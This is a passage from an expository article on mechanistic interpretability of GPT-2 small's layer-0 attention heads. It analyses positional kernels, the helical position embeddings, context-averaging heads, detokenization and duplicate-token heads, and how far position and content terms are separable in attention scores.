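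Key 3 accounts for 1.78 of the 1.93 nats, although the most striking effect of content is to raise key 0. This is because the sum is weighted by $P$, which gives the most weight to keys that would receive attention without the term. With $P$ and $Q$ swapped, the contributions are 2.39 and 0.21 nats, and key 0 accounts for most of the larger one. Both directions are valid, but numbers from one are not comparable with numbers from the other.

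Contributions of this kind are not additive. In the example they sum to 2.04 nats, but removing position and content together leaves equal weights of 0.25, which are only 0.82 nats from the full pattern. Removing both changes the pattern less than removing content alone, because without content the kernel puts 64% of the attention on key 3, which is far too much, while equal weights put only 25% there.

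Terms that favour the same key produce the opposite error. Suppose two terms each favour the first of two keys by 6. Removing either term still leaves a lead of 6, so the first key keeps more than 99% of the attention and each term scores about 0.01 nats. Removing both gives a divergence of 5.3 nats. Someone who read the two small scores as shares of the pattern would wrongly conclude that neither term matters, although the two together determine the pattern.

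Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, found real terms of similar size with very different effects. They changed the internal vector at one of ten positions in three newer models and asked each model which position had changed, if any. In a selected group of heads, they split the resulting change in attention scores into a term from the altered keys and a term from the altered query. The terms were similar in size, but subtracting the key term moved the attention pattern three to seven times as far as subtracting the query term, which was spread thinly over the whole text. They measured this distance in the opposite direction from Kamoda and colleagues.

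Even a good measure of how much the attention pattern changes only weakly predicts how much the model's answers change. In Gemma 3, removing the key term lowered accuracy from 84% to 58%, while removing the query term lowered it by less than one percentage point. In Llama 3.1, the ratio between the two terms' KL divergences was nearly the same as in Gemma 3, about 3 to 1, but the drops in accuracy were 4 and 2 percentage points.

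### Checking a reading

A table computed from weights is a prediction about attention. It may omit terms that outweigh the ones it shows, it fixes scales that vary in practice, and it includes combinations of tokens and positions that never occur. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) describe another difficulty they met when splitting attention scores in a Claude model. The terms for a key add up to its score, but the key may receive the most attention because something lowered the scores of other keys. An explanation of why a head attends to one key may therefore have to include why it doesn't attend to others, and the researchers had no automatic way to find those cases.

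The readings that have held up best were tested by experiment. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 one-layer transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. After division by the square root of the head dimension, raising a key's number by one raised its attention score by 1.24 on average, or about 78 over the whole range. The position entries averaged only 0.31 in size. Gross and colleagues concluded that position was unimportant and then set its terms to zero, which changed average accuracy from 99.92% to 99.93%.

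*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* breaks the query and key matrices into simple components, so a score becomes a sum over pairs of components. One pair strongly favored nearby keys in several heads, and both of its components were active on more than 96% of tokens. This suggested that the pair makes those heads attend to recent tokens. To test this, the researchers removed the pair's query component, which sharply reduced attention to recent tokens. Removing most other query components changed average attention very little. The table depends on text as well as weights, because the researchers had to take the sign of each interaction from the components' average activity on text.

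A failed intervention is harder to interpret. To change what the Claude model predicted, Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10% of its heads. They suspect that when one head stops attending to a token, a head in a later layer takes over. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many interventions. A term can thus be essential to one head's pattern even if deleting it leaves the model's output almost unchanged.

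Comparing the terms with attention on real text avoids this problem because it tests the head directly. For queries at position 500 in OpenWebText, Kamoda and colleagues found that L0H7 attends to nearby tokens much as its position terms predict, while L0H1 does not, because its content terms are too strong.

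## What do the position terms contribute in the first layer?

Two of the six terms, bias-to-position and position-to-position, contain no token embedding, so tokens affect them only through the LayerNorm scales. Kamoda and colleagues plotted both terms for all twelve heads in layer 0. They found that bias-to-position rises nearly linearly with the key's position, while position-to-position oscillates.

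### The rising line

Each head has a single bias-to-position curve over the 1,024 positions. In L0H1 and L0H7, the two heads that Kamoda and colleagues discuss in detail, the curve rises almost steadily except at the first and last few positions. *Attention Bias and Positional Encoding (GPT2)* plots the same product for every head in the layer, without LayerNorm's scale. It also reports higher values for nearby tokens than for distant ones.

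Because of the causal mask, a rising line favours the most recent tokens. If the line were perfectly straight, we could work out the resulting attention exactly. Suppose that the term, after division by 8, grows by $a$ from each position to the next. Softmax on this term alone then gives

$$\frac{e^{aj}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{am}} = \frac{e^{-a(i-j)}}{\sum_{d=0}^{i} e^{-ad}}$$

where the second form comes from dividing the top and bottom by $e^{ai}$. The numerator now depends only on the distance $i-j$.

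With $a = 0.02$, for example, a query at position 500 gives a key 50 tokens back 37% as much weight as its own position, and it gives the key at position 0 only 0.005% as much. A query at position 10 still gives the oldest key 82% as much. So a small slope has little effect at the start of a text, where all the keys are recent, but a large effect later on.

Kamoda and colleagues compare this line to ALiBi, a later method that subtracts a penalty proportional to distance from each attention score. If the line is perfectly straight, the two have the same effect. ALiBi adds $-a(i-j) = aj - ai$ to each score, and the $-ai$ part is the same for all of a query's keys, so it cancels in the softmax. ALiBi's slopes are fixed before training, while GPT-2 learned its own, although nothing in its design favors recent tokens.

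### The waves and the helix

The position-to-position term has a separate curve for each query. For a query at position 500, Kamoda and colleagues found that the curve is wavy and is high for keys near the query. They relate the waves to earlier work on RoBERTa, an encoder model that also learned its position embeddings, which turned out to be roughly sinusoidal.

Both the line and the waves make sense given the geometry of GPT-2's position embeddings. Yedidia (2023), in *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix*, found that the three directions along which the embeddings vary most account for about 90% of the variance. Along these directions, the embeddings form a helix with the first positions at one end and the last at the other. Of the nine GPT-2 models that Yedidia plotted, four from OpenAI and five from Stanford, only GPT-2 XL lacks a clear helix. In OpenAI's models, the helix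 is less regular over roughly the first 100 positions. Positions 0 and 1023 are outliers.

We can write an ideal helix as

$$p_j = m + j\,u + r\,(\cos \omega j \; v + \sin \omega j \; w)$$

where $m$ is a fixed starting point, $u$ is the direction of the axis, $v$ and $w$ span the circle, $r$ is the radius and $\omega$ is the angle turned per position. For a given query, and with the scales fixed, every position term is the dot product of $p_j$ with some vector that doesn't depend on the key. As the key moves along the text, the term must therefore have the form

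$$A + B\,j + R \cos(\omega j + \varphi)$$

An ideal helix allows no other shape than a line plus a single wave. For bias-to-position, the fixed vector is $b_Q W_K^\top$, which mostly picks up the axis. For position-to-position, it is $p_i W_{QK}$, which changes with the query. If the head's query-key matrix makes $\varphi$ equal to $-\omega i$, one crest of the wave always sits at the query. This is the circle argument that Elhage and colleagues sketched, and the helix gives GPT-2 the roughly circular embeddings it requires. (The fit is only approximate. A head can also amplify the tenth of the variance that is outside the three directions, so its curves need not follow the formula closely.)

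The query bias is also better suited than the position embeddings to supplying a steady slope, because it gives every query the same slope. If a head instead got its slope by multiplying the axis part of the query by the axis part of the key, the slope would change with the query's position, and the preference for recent tokens would be stronger at one end of the text than at the other.

Yedidia could not explain why training produced a helix. One reader of the post suggested that a helix lets a head look back a fixed number of tokens by applying the same rotation at every position. Another pointed out that a straight line with 1,024 well-separated points would need some very long vectors, and that LayerNorm would undo differences in length. Both ideas are plausible, but neither reader offered a test.

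Kamoda and colleagues offer a better explanation for the outlier at position 1023. They plotted L0H0's position-to-position term, without LayerNorm, for queries at the last five positions. The curves for positions 1019 to 1022 nearly coincide, while the one for 1023 is flat and close to zero. They suspect that training never included a loss for the 1,025th token, which position 1023 would have to predict. The causal mask stops earlier queries from attending to position 1023, so its embedding could affect only this prediction. If they are right, the embedding received no training signal.

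### The sum at position 500

Kamoda and colleagues then added the two terms for a query at position 500, divided the sum by 8 and applied softmax. The resulting weights concentrate on nearby tokens, and the waves almost entirely disappear.

The waves are visible in the scores but vanish from the weights because the line suppresses every crest after the one at the query. One full wave back from the query, the cosine is at its maximum again, so the wave gives that key the same score as the key at the query's own position, and only the line separates the two. If the wave repeats every $T$ positions, the key at the second crest gets $e^{-aT}$ times the weight of the key at the first. With the earlier slope of 0.02 and an invented period of 300 positions, that is $e^{-6}$, or 0.25%. The wave's height doesn't affect this ratio, but a higher wave sharpens the crest at the query, which strengthens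 the preference for nearby tokens.

L0H7's attention on OpenWebText follows this prediction, at least over the last few positions before the query, which are the ones Kamoda and colleagues compared. L0H1's attention does not, because its content-to-content scores for matching tokens reach about 100 before division by 8, while its position-to-position scores vary by only about 40. L0H1's position terms still shape its kernel, but the kernel alone poorly predicts where the head attends.

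### Three kinds of kernel

The curves above leave out the content-to-position term, which the positional kernel includes. Gibson computed the kernel for every head in layer 0, with " the" as the query at position 500, and found three kinds of kernel.

- Local kernels put nearly all their weight on the last few positions.
- Slowly decaying kernels fall off gradually over about 50 tokens.
- Uniform kernels give roughly equal weight to every position up to the query.

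Gibson reports that the kernels tend to keep their shape as the query moves through the text. The helix helps explain this. A linear term in the scores, combined with the mask, gives weights that depend on the distance between query and key. A wave whose crest follows the query does too, and so does the sum of the two. This explanation should hold less well over about the first 100 positions, where the helix is less regular and the mask leaves few keys.

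The LayerNorm scale could still disrupt the pattern if it changed with position. Gibson (2025), in *Positional embeddings in GPT-2 lie near(ish) the surface of a hypersphere*, plotted the lengths of the position embeddings in three sizes of GPT-2 and found only moderate variation after the first 100 positions. A given token therefore has nearly the same scale at any of these later positions.

The kernels also depend only weakly on the query token. Kamoda and colleagues' removal measure is consistent with this. In L0H1 and L0H7, removing the bias-to-position or position-to-position term changes the attention pattern a good deal, while removing content-to-position, the only position term that contains the query's token embedding, changes it less. Gibson describes both regularities without quantifying them, so they are best taken as tendencies, but they do justify speaking of "the kernel of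 a head" without naming a query each time.

### What a broad kernel buys

A local kernel is useful because neighbouring tokens often belong to the same word or phrase. A broad kernel helps by making the softmax denominator predictable, which makes the head's output much simpler to describe.

When the attention weight is written as a product of kernel and content factor, its denominator is

$$D_i = \sum_{m \le i} \kappa_{im} f_{im}$$

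The softmax denominator $D_i$ sums over every token in the text so far, so the weight on one token depends on all the others. This makes softmax attention awkward to analyse. If $D_i$ were constant, each token's contribution could be computed separately.

To see when it is nearly constant, fix the query's token and position, and treat the earlier tokens as independent draws from the same distribution, as Gibson does. The content factor of each earlier key is then a random number with some variance $v$. Variances of independent quantities add, and multiplying a quantity by $\kappa$ multiplies its variance by $\kappa^2$. So

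$$\mathrm{Var}(D_i) = v \sum_{j < i} \kappa_{ij}^2$$

The sum leaves out the query's own key because that key's token is fixed. If a kernel spreads its weight evenly over $n$ earlier keys, the squared weights sum to $1/n$, so the denominator varies less when the weight is spread over more keys.

The table gives this calculation for three idealised kernels and a query at position 500, assuming that the content factor's standard deviation equals its mean.

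| Kernel | Sum of squared weights | Standard deviation of the denominator, relative to the mean content factor |
|---|---|---|
| Even over the current token and the four before it | 0.16 | 40% |
| Decaying by a factor of $e$ every 50 tokens | 0.0096 | 10% |
| Even over all 501 positions | 0.0020 | 4% |

Gibson also gives two inequalities that use this to limit how often large deviations occur. By Chebyshev's inequality, which requires only the variance, the middle kernel's denominator would differ from its average by more than 30% at most 11% of the time.

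The denominator is stable only if the kernel is broad and the content factor varies little between tokens. Suppose a head with a uniform kernel strongly favors one particular token, which makes up one in a thousand tokens of the text. Its content factor is 1,000 for that token and 1 for everything else. The content factor then has a mean of about 2 and a variance of about 997, so the denominator's standard deviation is about 1.4, or 70% of its mean.

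Gibson identified six slowly decaying heads that meet both conditions well enough: L0H0, L0H2, L0H6, L0H8, L0H9 and L0H10. Words in real text cluster by topic, so tokens are not independent draws and the formula needed checking on text. With " the" as the query throughout, each head's denominator stayed moderately stable along a given text, relative to its usual value at each position. Across 1,000 OpenWebText samples, with the query in the middle of the context, each head's denominators clustered around a central value, tightly for some heads and loosely for others.

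The variance argument supports only the first of these findings. It predicts that the denominator settles near the average for the text's own mix of tokens, but that average could differ for every text. Ordinary English texts mostly have similar averages, which is an empirical fact that does not follow from the argument. This similarity holds least well for L0H0, L0H6 and L0H8, whose content factors depend on whether a token is a stop word (a common function word such as " the" or " of"). Their denominators therefore vary with the density of stop words.

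### A weighted bag of recent tokens

Once the denominators are constants, the six heads become simple. Write $v_h(t)$ for the vector that head $h$ adds to the residual stream when it gives token $t$ its full attention. (This vector also depends a little on position. Gibson uses the query's position for all keys, which is reasonable because most of the attention is nearby.) The six kernels are similar enough for Gibson to replace them with a single median kernel $\kappa$. The combined output of the six heads is then approximately

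$$\sum_{j \le i} \kappa_{ij}\, g(t_j), \qquad g(t) = \sum_{h} \frac{f_h(t)\, v_h(t)}{D_h}$$

where $t_j$ is the token at position $j$. The vector $g(t)$ depends on the token $t$ and, for a fixed query, on nothing else in the text. The six heads add up one such vector for every recent token, with smaller weights for older ones. Gibson calls this the contextual circuit. It is a version of the "bag of words" used in older text classifiers, which counts words and ignores their order. Here order matters only through the fading. With a decay length of 50 tokens, a word 50 tokens back counts 37% as much as the newest one, and a word 150 tokens back counts 5% as much.

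If this is right, a prediction that ignores position should be accurate for these heads. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) makes such a prediction for every head in GPT-2, using averages over token types. The prediction error, measured as one minus the cosine between the real and predicted outputs, was 0.033 for L0H10 and 0.091 for L0H8, compared with a median of 0.272 over all 144 heads.

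This is only partial support. The other four heads are not among the fifteen with the lowest errors, and low errors are not specific to broad kernels, since L0H1 scored 0.001. Adler and colleagues also found that L0H10 and L0H8 matter for the rest of the model's average behaviour. In their simulation of how average token representations develop through the layers, dropping L0H10 did the second most damage of any head, and dropping L0H8 did the seventh most.

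### Finding neurons from the weights

The feed-forward step in layer 0 contains 3,072 neurons. Each one takes the dot product of its input with a learned vector of 768 weights and responds if the result is high enough. Taking the dot product of those weights with $g(t)$ gives one number for each token in the vocabulary, which is how far that token pushes the neuron up or down. The six heads' total effect on the neuron is the sum of these numbers over the recent text, weighted by the kernel. (There is another LayerNorm before the feed-forward step, whose scale Gibson also treats as constant for a fixed query.)

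All of this comes from the weights except the six denominators. Gibson took those from a single "calibration text" with an average density of stop words, using " the" in the middle of the context as the query. Gibson then ranked each neuron's token contributions by size and kept the neurons whose 20th largest contribution exceeded 5.0. This left at least 100 neurons, most of which respond to a recognisable topic or style, such as astronomy, religion, sport or program code.

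Neuron 704 distinguishes Commonwealth English from American English. The tokens that push it up most include " favour", " behaviour", " centre", " whilst", " London" and " NHS". Those that push it down most include " favor", " behavior", " center", " gotten", " Texas" and " baseball". Some word fragments also have large effects. For example, " recogn" pushes the neuron up and " recognize" pushes it down, probably because GPT-2 has a single token for the American spelling but splits the British one into pieces.

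The neuron adds up many small pieces of evidence, much as a naive Bayes classifier does, so no single token decides the result. In an American newspaper, enough American spellings would outweigh a mention of London. Because the evidence includes places and institutions as well as spelling, a British writer's article about baseball should give a weaker signal than one about Manchester.

Neuron 704 did not activate on the calibration text, which is good evidence that the method finds properties of the model and doesn't just describe that text. Researchers usually find such neurons by running a model over a large corpus and looking for whatever activates each one, which can mislead if the corpus lacks the right examples.

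The published list of neurons probably looks tidier than the full set. Gibson had the language model DeepSeek-R1 write the labels and told it to leave out neurons dominated by "glitch tokens" (odd strings that rarely occur in text). Gibson also removed neurons whose tokens reflected offensive stereotypes. The list shows that many interpretable neurons exist, but not what share of the selected neurons are interpretable.

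### How accurate is the approximation?

To test the circuit, Gibson replaced the token at each position with " the", one position at a time, ran the model, and measured what the six heads contributed to each neuron. Over 1,000 random texts from OpenWebText, the median correlation between the predicted and measured contributions was 0.95, and the median share of variance left unexplained was 14%. A correlation of 0.95 would leave about 10% unexplained after the best possible rescaling, so some of the error is probably a consistent offset or a wrong scale. Gibson noticed a small systematic bias in some neurons but had no explanation for it.

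These figures apply to the six heads' contribution when the query is " the". They don't measure how well the circuit predicts a neuron's total input, which also depends on the other six heads and on the current token itself. They also don't cover other query tokens, for which the denominators would need to be recalibrated.

The approximation is weakest on texts with an unusual mix of tokens. Program code has few ordinary stop words and gives L0H6 and L0H8 outlying denominators. In L0H2, a sample of Java code settled around a clearly different value from the other texts. On the Bible, the circuit consistently underestimates the six heads' contribution to neuron 1710, which responds to religious text. The estimate was good for neuron 508, which responds to astronomy, and both texts in that test had a typical density of stop words.

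A wrong denominator scales all of a head's estimated contributions by the same factor, so the ranking of tokens within that head is unaffected. If the true denominator is 0.7 times the calibrated one, for example, the real contributions are all 1.43 times the estimates. This is why the circuit can be used to identify what a neuron responds to even on texts where its estimates of the response's strength are wrong. The errors are more serious when the six heads are off by different factors, because the heads' contributions relative to each other are then wrong too. Gibson suggests calibrating on a program when studying code, or sorting texts into groups with similar denominators and calibrating each group separately.

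## What do the content terms contribute in the first layer?

In layer 0, the content-to-content table contains a score for every pair of tokens in the vocabulary. Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022) had already interpreted query-key matrices as tables of token pairs in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, mainly for GPT-2 medium, but they left out LayerNorm and the biases. Kamoda and colleagues included both in their tables for layer 0.

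### Copies and partners

Kamoda and colleagues' plots of this table show a bright diagonal for some heads but not others. L0H1 has a diagonal, and a query token's highest entry is usually for the same token as a key. Its entries run from about −47 to 127 before division by 8. L0H7 has no diagonal, and its entries run from about −35 to 31.

In L0H7, the highest entries in a row often belong to tokens that come just before the query token in ordinary text. For "iens", " sap" ranks first among all 50,257 tokens and "Al" ranks second, which gives " sapiens" and "Aliens". For "yo", the top token is "Tok". The same pattern appears in names and compounds, where " Albert" ranks first for " Einstein" and the top eight for " chloride" include " aluminum", " copper", " vinyl" and " sodium".

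This looks like a first step in detokenization, the joining of word fragments into words. Kaplan, Oren and colleagues found in *From Tokens to Words* (2025) that language models combine the pieces of a word into a representation of the whole word at its last token, mostly in the early and middle layers. For that to happen at "iens", some attention head has to move information about " sap" to that position.

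The examples are a selection, though, and some come from heads other than L0H7. L0H4 also ranks " sap" first for "iens", and L0H1 ranks " Barack" third for " Obama" despite its diagonal. The exact ranks are also somewhat uncertain, since one of the paper's two lists for " Jackson" puts " Peter" first and the other puts " Michael" first.

### The bigram test

To compare heads systematically, Kamoda and colleagues checked the tables against bigrams, pairs of adjacent tokens, in OpenWebText. For each query token, they took all the content-to-content entries in its row and counted how often each key token comes directly before the query token in the corpus. They then computed the share of those occurrences with an entry above a threshold, and varied the threshold to trace a curve.

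The area under this curve, the AUROC, is roughly the probability that a token drawn from the query's actual predecessors has a higher entry than a token drawn from the rest of the vocabulary. A value of 1 means the actual predecessors always rank higher, and a random ranking would give 0.5. For "iens", L0H7 scores 0.90 and L0H1 scores 0.57. Of the twelve heads, L0H7 has the highest average score over all query tokens (0.88) and L0H5 has the lowest (0.29).

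Kamoda and colleagues argue that heads with a diagonal are less likely to help with detokenization, because a fragment has to be joined to a different token, not to a copy of itself. That is reasonable, but the diagonal can't explain the low AUROC, because it is one entry in a row of 50,257 and changes the area by only about 0.00002. A score of 0.29 means that actual predecessors usually rank below other tokens in the row. Perhaps these heads also give high entries to tokens that resemble the query. Similar tokens are often alternatives to each other, so they may seldom be adjacent. For example, " Monday" rarely comes right before " Tuesday".

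The test also counts every occurrence, so common tokens such as " the" and " of", which come before many others, have a large effect on the result. A head that gave common tokens higher entries in every row would score well without matching any particular pair. Ranking the keys by frequency alone would provide a baseline, but the published test doesn't include one.

A preference that is the same in every row is also not uniquely assigned to this term, because moving a constant between the two embedding tables can shift it to or from position-to-content. That shift would change the AUROC. Running the test on the sum of the three terms that end in content would largely avoid this problem.

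### A preference for rare tokens

Kamoda and colleagues compared each token's bias-to-content score with how often the token occurs in OpenWebText. The rank correlation is −0.68 for L0H7 and −0.31 for L0H1, so both heads favour rare tokens as keys, but L0H7 does so much more consistently.

When Kamoda and colleagues removed one term at a time, taking out bias-to-content changed the attention pattern a lot, while taking out position-to-content changed it less. Dar and colleagues' tables leave out the biases, so they omit a term that matters in layer 0.

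The preference must arise mostly because the query bias term depends on frequency through the direction of the embeddings rather than their length. Rare tokens tend to have longer embeddings, but LayerNorm nearly equalises the lengths, and the correlation is still there afterwards.

In L0H7, the preference may complement the matching of pairs. " The" and " of" precede so many tokens that finding one of them before a word says little about what the word belongs to. " Sap" before "iens" says a lot. If content-to-content roughly follows how often two tokens occur together, and bias-to-content lowers the score of keys that are common everywhere, their sum would resemble pointwise mutual information, a standard measure of how strongly two words are associated:

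$$\ln \frac{P(\text{key} \mid \text{query})}{P(\text{key})}$$

This is a conjecture. The two correlations are compatible with it, but testing it would require comparing the sum with actual values of this measure.

### Why L0H1 attends to its own token

L0H1's position terms are poor predictors of its attention on real text because its content terms are stronger. The head attends mostly to the query's own position rather than spreading its attention over nearby tokens. Converting the score differences into ratios of attention weights shows how much stronger the content terms are.

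| Comparison | Difference in score | Divided by 8 | Ratio of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0H1, position-to-position: highest against lowest | 40 | 5 | 150 |
| L0H1, content-to-content: matching token at 100 against a token at 0 | 100 | 12.5 | 270,000 |
| L0H7, content-to-content: best partner at 31 against a token at 0 | 31 | 3.9 | 48 |

With a factor of 270,000, a single matching token would receive 99.8% of the attention, even among 500 others that score 0 and are equally well placed. The position-to-position term contributes a factor of at most about 150, which is too small to offset this.

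A query always has at least one matching key, the one at its own position, so L0H1 looks positional on an averaged attention map even though it mainly matches tokens.

L0H7 has no such guaranteed match. Its average attention follows the position terms because strong partners such as " sap" appear for only some queries, usually just before the query, where the position terms already favour them. Content can therefore have a large effect on individual words even though the prediction agrees with the average.

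### Duplicate-token heads

If the query token has occurred earlier in the text, L0H1 has two matching keys, the earlier copy and the current token. Both contain the same token, so all three of their content terms are the same, apart from small differences in the LayerNorm scales. The position terms determine how the attention is divided between them. If the kernel falls by a factor of $e$ every 50 tokens, for instance, a copy 50 tokens back gets 27% and the current token gets 73%. A copy 100 tokens back gets 12%.

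*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) studied how GPT-2 chooses between two names when completing a sentence. It calls heads "duplicate token heads" if they attend from a token to earlier copies of it. To check that these heads do so outside that task, the researchers fed the model random token sequences, each repeated once, and measured the attention from each repeated token to its first occurrence, 100 tokens earlier. L0H1 was among the three highest-scoring heads in the model. Since the tokens were random, grammar and meaning can't explain the result.

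L0H10 did not stand out in this test, although it had acted as a duplicate-token head in the name task. On ordinary text, the researchers saw it attend strongly to the current token and, when that token was a repeated name, to an earlier copy. So L0H10's matching seems to depend on the kind of token, while L0H1's is more general. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023) also found that L0H1 contributes when GPT-2 continues sequences such as numbers, and attributed its role to the many repeated tokens in the prompts, not to the sequences themselves.

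*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) examined what the heads write to the residual stream. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite a model's internal vectors as sums of a few features from a large dictionary, ideally each with a recognisable meaning. The researchers inspected the ten features most strongly associated with each head. For L0H5, nine of the ten concerned duplicate tokens. For L0H1, the top six were all variants of the word "of".

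The result for L0H1 fits a head that mostly attends to its own token, though it seems to conflict with L0H1's role as a duplicate-token head. At " of", a head that mostly attends to its own token mainly outputs information about " of". This would also explain why Adler and colleagues could predict L0H1's output from average behaviour with an error of only 0.001. The evidence from features is limited, however, because it covers only ten of them. The researchers also warn that a head can appear to have one role because its other roles rank lower.

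### Sorting the twelve heads

Gibson sorted all twelve heads by their kernels and content factors. Three are detokenization heads, which attend mainly to the last five or so tokens and help detect known phrases. Two are duplicate-token heads, and six are the context heads that average over recent text. The role of the remaining head, L0H11, is uncertain. The table lists these groups alongside the AUROC scores.

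| Head | AUROC | Gibson's group | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0H7 | 0.88 | detokenization | local |
| L0H11 | 0.81 | uncertain | nearly uniform |
| L0H6 | 0.79 | context | slowly decaying |
| L0H0 | 0.73 | context | slowly decaying |
| L0H4 | 0.69 | detokenization | local |
| L0H3 | 0.63 | detokenization | local |
| L0H10 | 0.62 | context | slowly decaying |
| L0H2 | 0.55 | context | slowly decaying |
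| L0H8 | 0.44 | context | slowly decaying |
| L0H1 | 0.40 | duplicate tokens | slowly decaying |
| L0H9 | 0.40 | context | slowly decaying |
| L0H5 | 0.29 | duplicate tokens | nearly uniform |

Both methods classify L0H7 as a detokenization head, but not L0H1 or L0H5. Their results differ most for L0H11, L0H6 and L0H0, which score higher on the bigram test than L0H4 and L0H3 but are not in Gibson's detokenization group.

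A likely explanation, which neither Gibson nor Kamoda and colleagues tested, is that the AUROC ignores position. It measures whether a head's content table favours the tokens that tend to come just before the query, but not whether the head can single out the token that actually does. The kernel largely determines how hard that is. Suppose that all the other keys have equal content terms, and ask how far ahead the preceding token's content score must be, before division by 8, for that token to receive half the attention of a query at position 500:

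- With a kernel spread evenly over the current token and the four before it, the preceding token competes with four others and needs a lead of $8 \ln 4$, or about 11.
- With a kernel that falls by a factor of $e$ every 50 tokens, it needs a lead of about 31.
- With a uniform kernel, it competes with 500 others and needs a lead of about 50.

L0H7's highest entries are around 31, far higher than its local kernel requires. If L0H7 had L0H11's nearly uniform kernel, the same entries would send much less than half of the attention from "iens" to " sap".

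A head with a broad kernel could still favour likely neighbours, because words that often appear next to each other also tend to appear in the same texts. The tokens " sodium" and " potassium" are likely in a passage about " chloride" even when they are several sentences away, and L0H10, one of the context heads, ranks " potassium" second and " sodium" third for " chloride". A head that gathers related words from the recent text would therefore pass the bigram test without joining adjacent words.

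Position may not be the only reason for the disagreement, because the AUROC covers one content term and Gibson's content factors include all three. With " the" as the query, Gibson found that L0H6 gives more weight to keywords than to stop words. Stop words are among the most common predecessors, so L0H6 might score lower if the test used its full content factor. Repeating the test with all the content terms and weighting each key by its kernel would show how much of the disagreement remains.

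### How much joining happens in layer 0?

Attending to the right fragment is only one step in producing a word. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) studied the whole process in twelve models, including GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 XL but not GPT-2 small. They took words that have their own token, such as "table", and gave them to the model in pieces, such as " ta" and "ble". They counted a split as successful if, near the end of the model, the vector at the last piece closely resembled the intact word's vector.

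They then paired a successful split with a failed one that ended in the same piece, and copied the residual stream at that piece from the successful run into the failed one. If the copied vector already contained the joined word, the failed run should end up close to the successful word. In GPT-2 Large and XL, copying the vector after layer 1 closed 2.3% of the gap, and the figure did not reach 80% until layer 7. In Llama 2, a newer model that encodes relative position directly in its attention, it reached 80% by layer 2. In all twelve models, attention first carried information from the earlier piece to the last one, and feed-forward steps then combined the two.

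Kamoda and colleagues suggest that layer 0 may contain the main mechanism of detokenization in GPT-2 small, because the model has only 12 layers. The results for larger GPT-2 models make this doubtful but don't settle it. It is safer to say that heads such as L0H7 start the process.

Busigin and Pinter suspect that models with learned position embeddings are slower because they must first recover relative distance from absolute positions. They did not test this, and L0H3, L0H4 and L0H7 already have local kernels in GPT-2 small's first layer, which fits this explanation poorly. The delay might instead come from the feed-forward steps that build the word.

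Their experiments on Llama 2 also raise the question of how much the choice of key matters. Swapping the attention patterns of successful and failed splits changed almost nothing, while swapping the value vectors of the first piece had a large effect. But each input contained only a start marker and two pieces, so the last piece had few other keys to attend to. In a text of several hundred tokens, a head has to pick out " sap" from many other tokens, so the content terms matter much more.

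## How separate are position and content?

Two of the six terms, position-to-content and content-to-position, combine a position with a token. If both were negligible, a head's score would be the sum of a pure position score and a pure content score.

### What the mixed terms could do

The position-to-content term lets the query's position affect which tokens a head favours. News articles, for example, often begin with a place and the name of an agency. A head specialised in them might strongly favour " London" and " Reuters" as keys for queries in the first thirty positions, but ignore them for queries at position 600.

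The content-to-position term lets the query's token affect which positions a head favours. For example, when the query is " sincerely", a hypothetical head specialised in correspondence could favour the first ten positions, where the recipient's name usually appears, regardless of which tokens are there.

Both imagined heads use absolute positions. The content-to-position term can't make "iens" attend to the previous token, because it doesn't contain the query's position, which is needed to identify the previous key. But it can change how strongly a token favours recent keys. On an ideal helix, this term is a line plus a wave as a function of key position, and the slope of the line can differ between query tokens. "iens" could have a steeper slope than " table", which would be useful because the previous token matters more for a fragment than for a complete word. Kamoda and colleagues point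 out that detokenization requires some switch of this kind, but leave finding it to future work.

### How much they do

Content-to-position probably doesn't contribute much to the switch, at least in L0H1 and L0H7. In the removal test by Kamoda and colleagues, both mixed terms mattered less to these heads' attention patterns than any of the other four terms. This ranking doesn't show that the mixed terms have no effect. Removing both at once would be a useful test, because the combined effect can't be found by adding the effects of removing each one separately.

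The result should also hold for centred embeddings, although Kamoda and colleagues didn't centre theirs. If the content-to-position term is nearly flat across keys for every query token, its average over query tokens is nearly flat too, so subtracting that average can't create a large effect. The same argument applies to the position-to-content term.

In later layers, a query's position may matter more. Adler and colleagues found three heads, L1H3, L1H8 and L2H7, that attend mostly to a special token at the start of the text. A linear regression on the query's position embedding explained 91% to 99.6% of the variance in the attention that token received. They concluded that the query's position controls the attention. The effect could be position-to-content or position-to-position, because the start token is always at the first position. Part of it could also come from the causal mask. A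 head with equal scores for all keys gives each one a weight of $1/(i+1)$ at position $i$, which changes smoothly with position.

### Nearly orthogonal embeddings

The usual explanation for small mixed terms is that token and position embeddings are nearly perpendicular, so their dot products are small. Gibson found that the cosine between the two kinds of embedding stays below 0.15 at all positions.

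Low cosines alone are weak evidence that position and content are separate, because two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.03 in size. Simon reports stronger evidence in a blog post on GPT-2's embeddings. About 30 directions capture almost all of the position embeddings, while the token embeddings spread over many more. Those 30 directions overlap heavily with the directions that token embeddings use least. If the two were unrelated, the 30 directions would contain only about 4% (30 out of 768) of the squared length of any given token direction.

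Simon also found a small overlap with the directions that token embeddings use most, and had no explanation for it. The overlap may come from a constant vector common to both embedding tables, since nothing in training determines how such a constant is divided between them. Simon's analysis didn't subtract the means, so repeating it with centred tables would test this.

The main position directions use only about 40 of the 768 coordinates, and token embeddings mostly use the others, so adding a position embedding to a token embedding is close to concatenating the two.

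Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, measured the cosine between the average vector at each position and the average vector of each text in all of GPT-2's layers, after subtracting the overall mean from both. The cosine was 0.051 on OpenWebText and 0.039 on WikiText, against a random baseline of about 0.1. The paper describes this figure as an average in one place and as a maximum in another. A maximum of 0.05 would be remarkably low, but an average of 0.05 would be close to what random directions give. A text's average vector reflects its topic more than it reflects any single token, so this cosine is only indirect evidence about the terms in an attention score.

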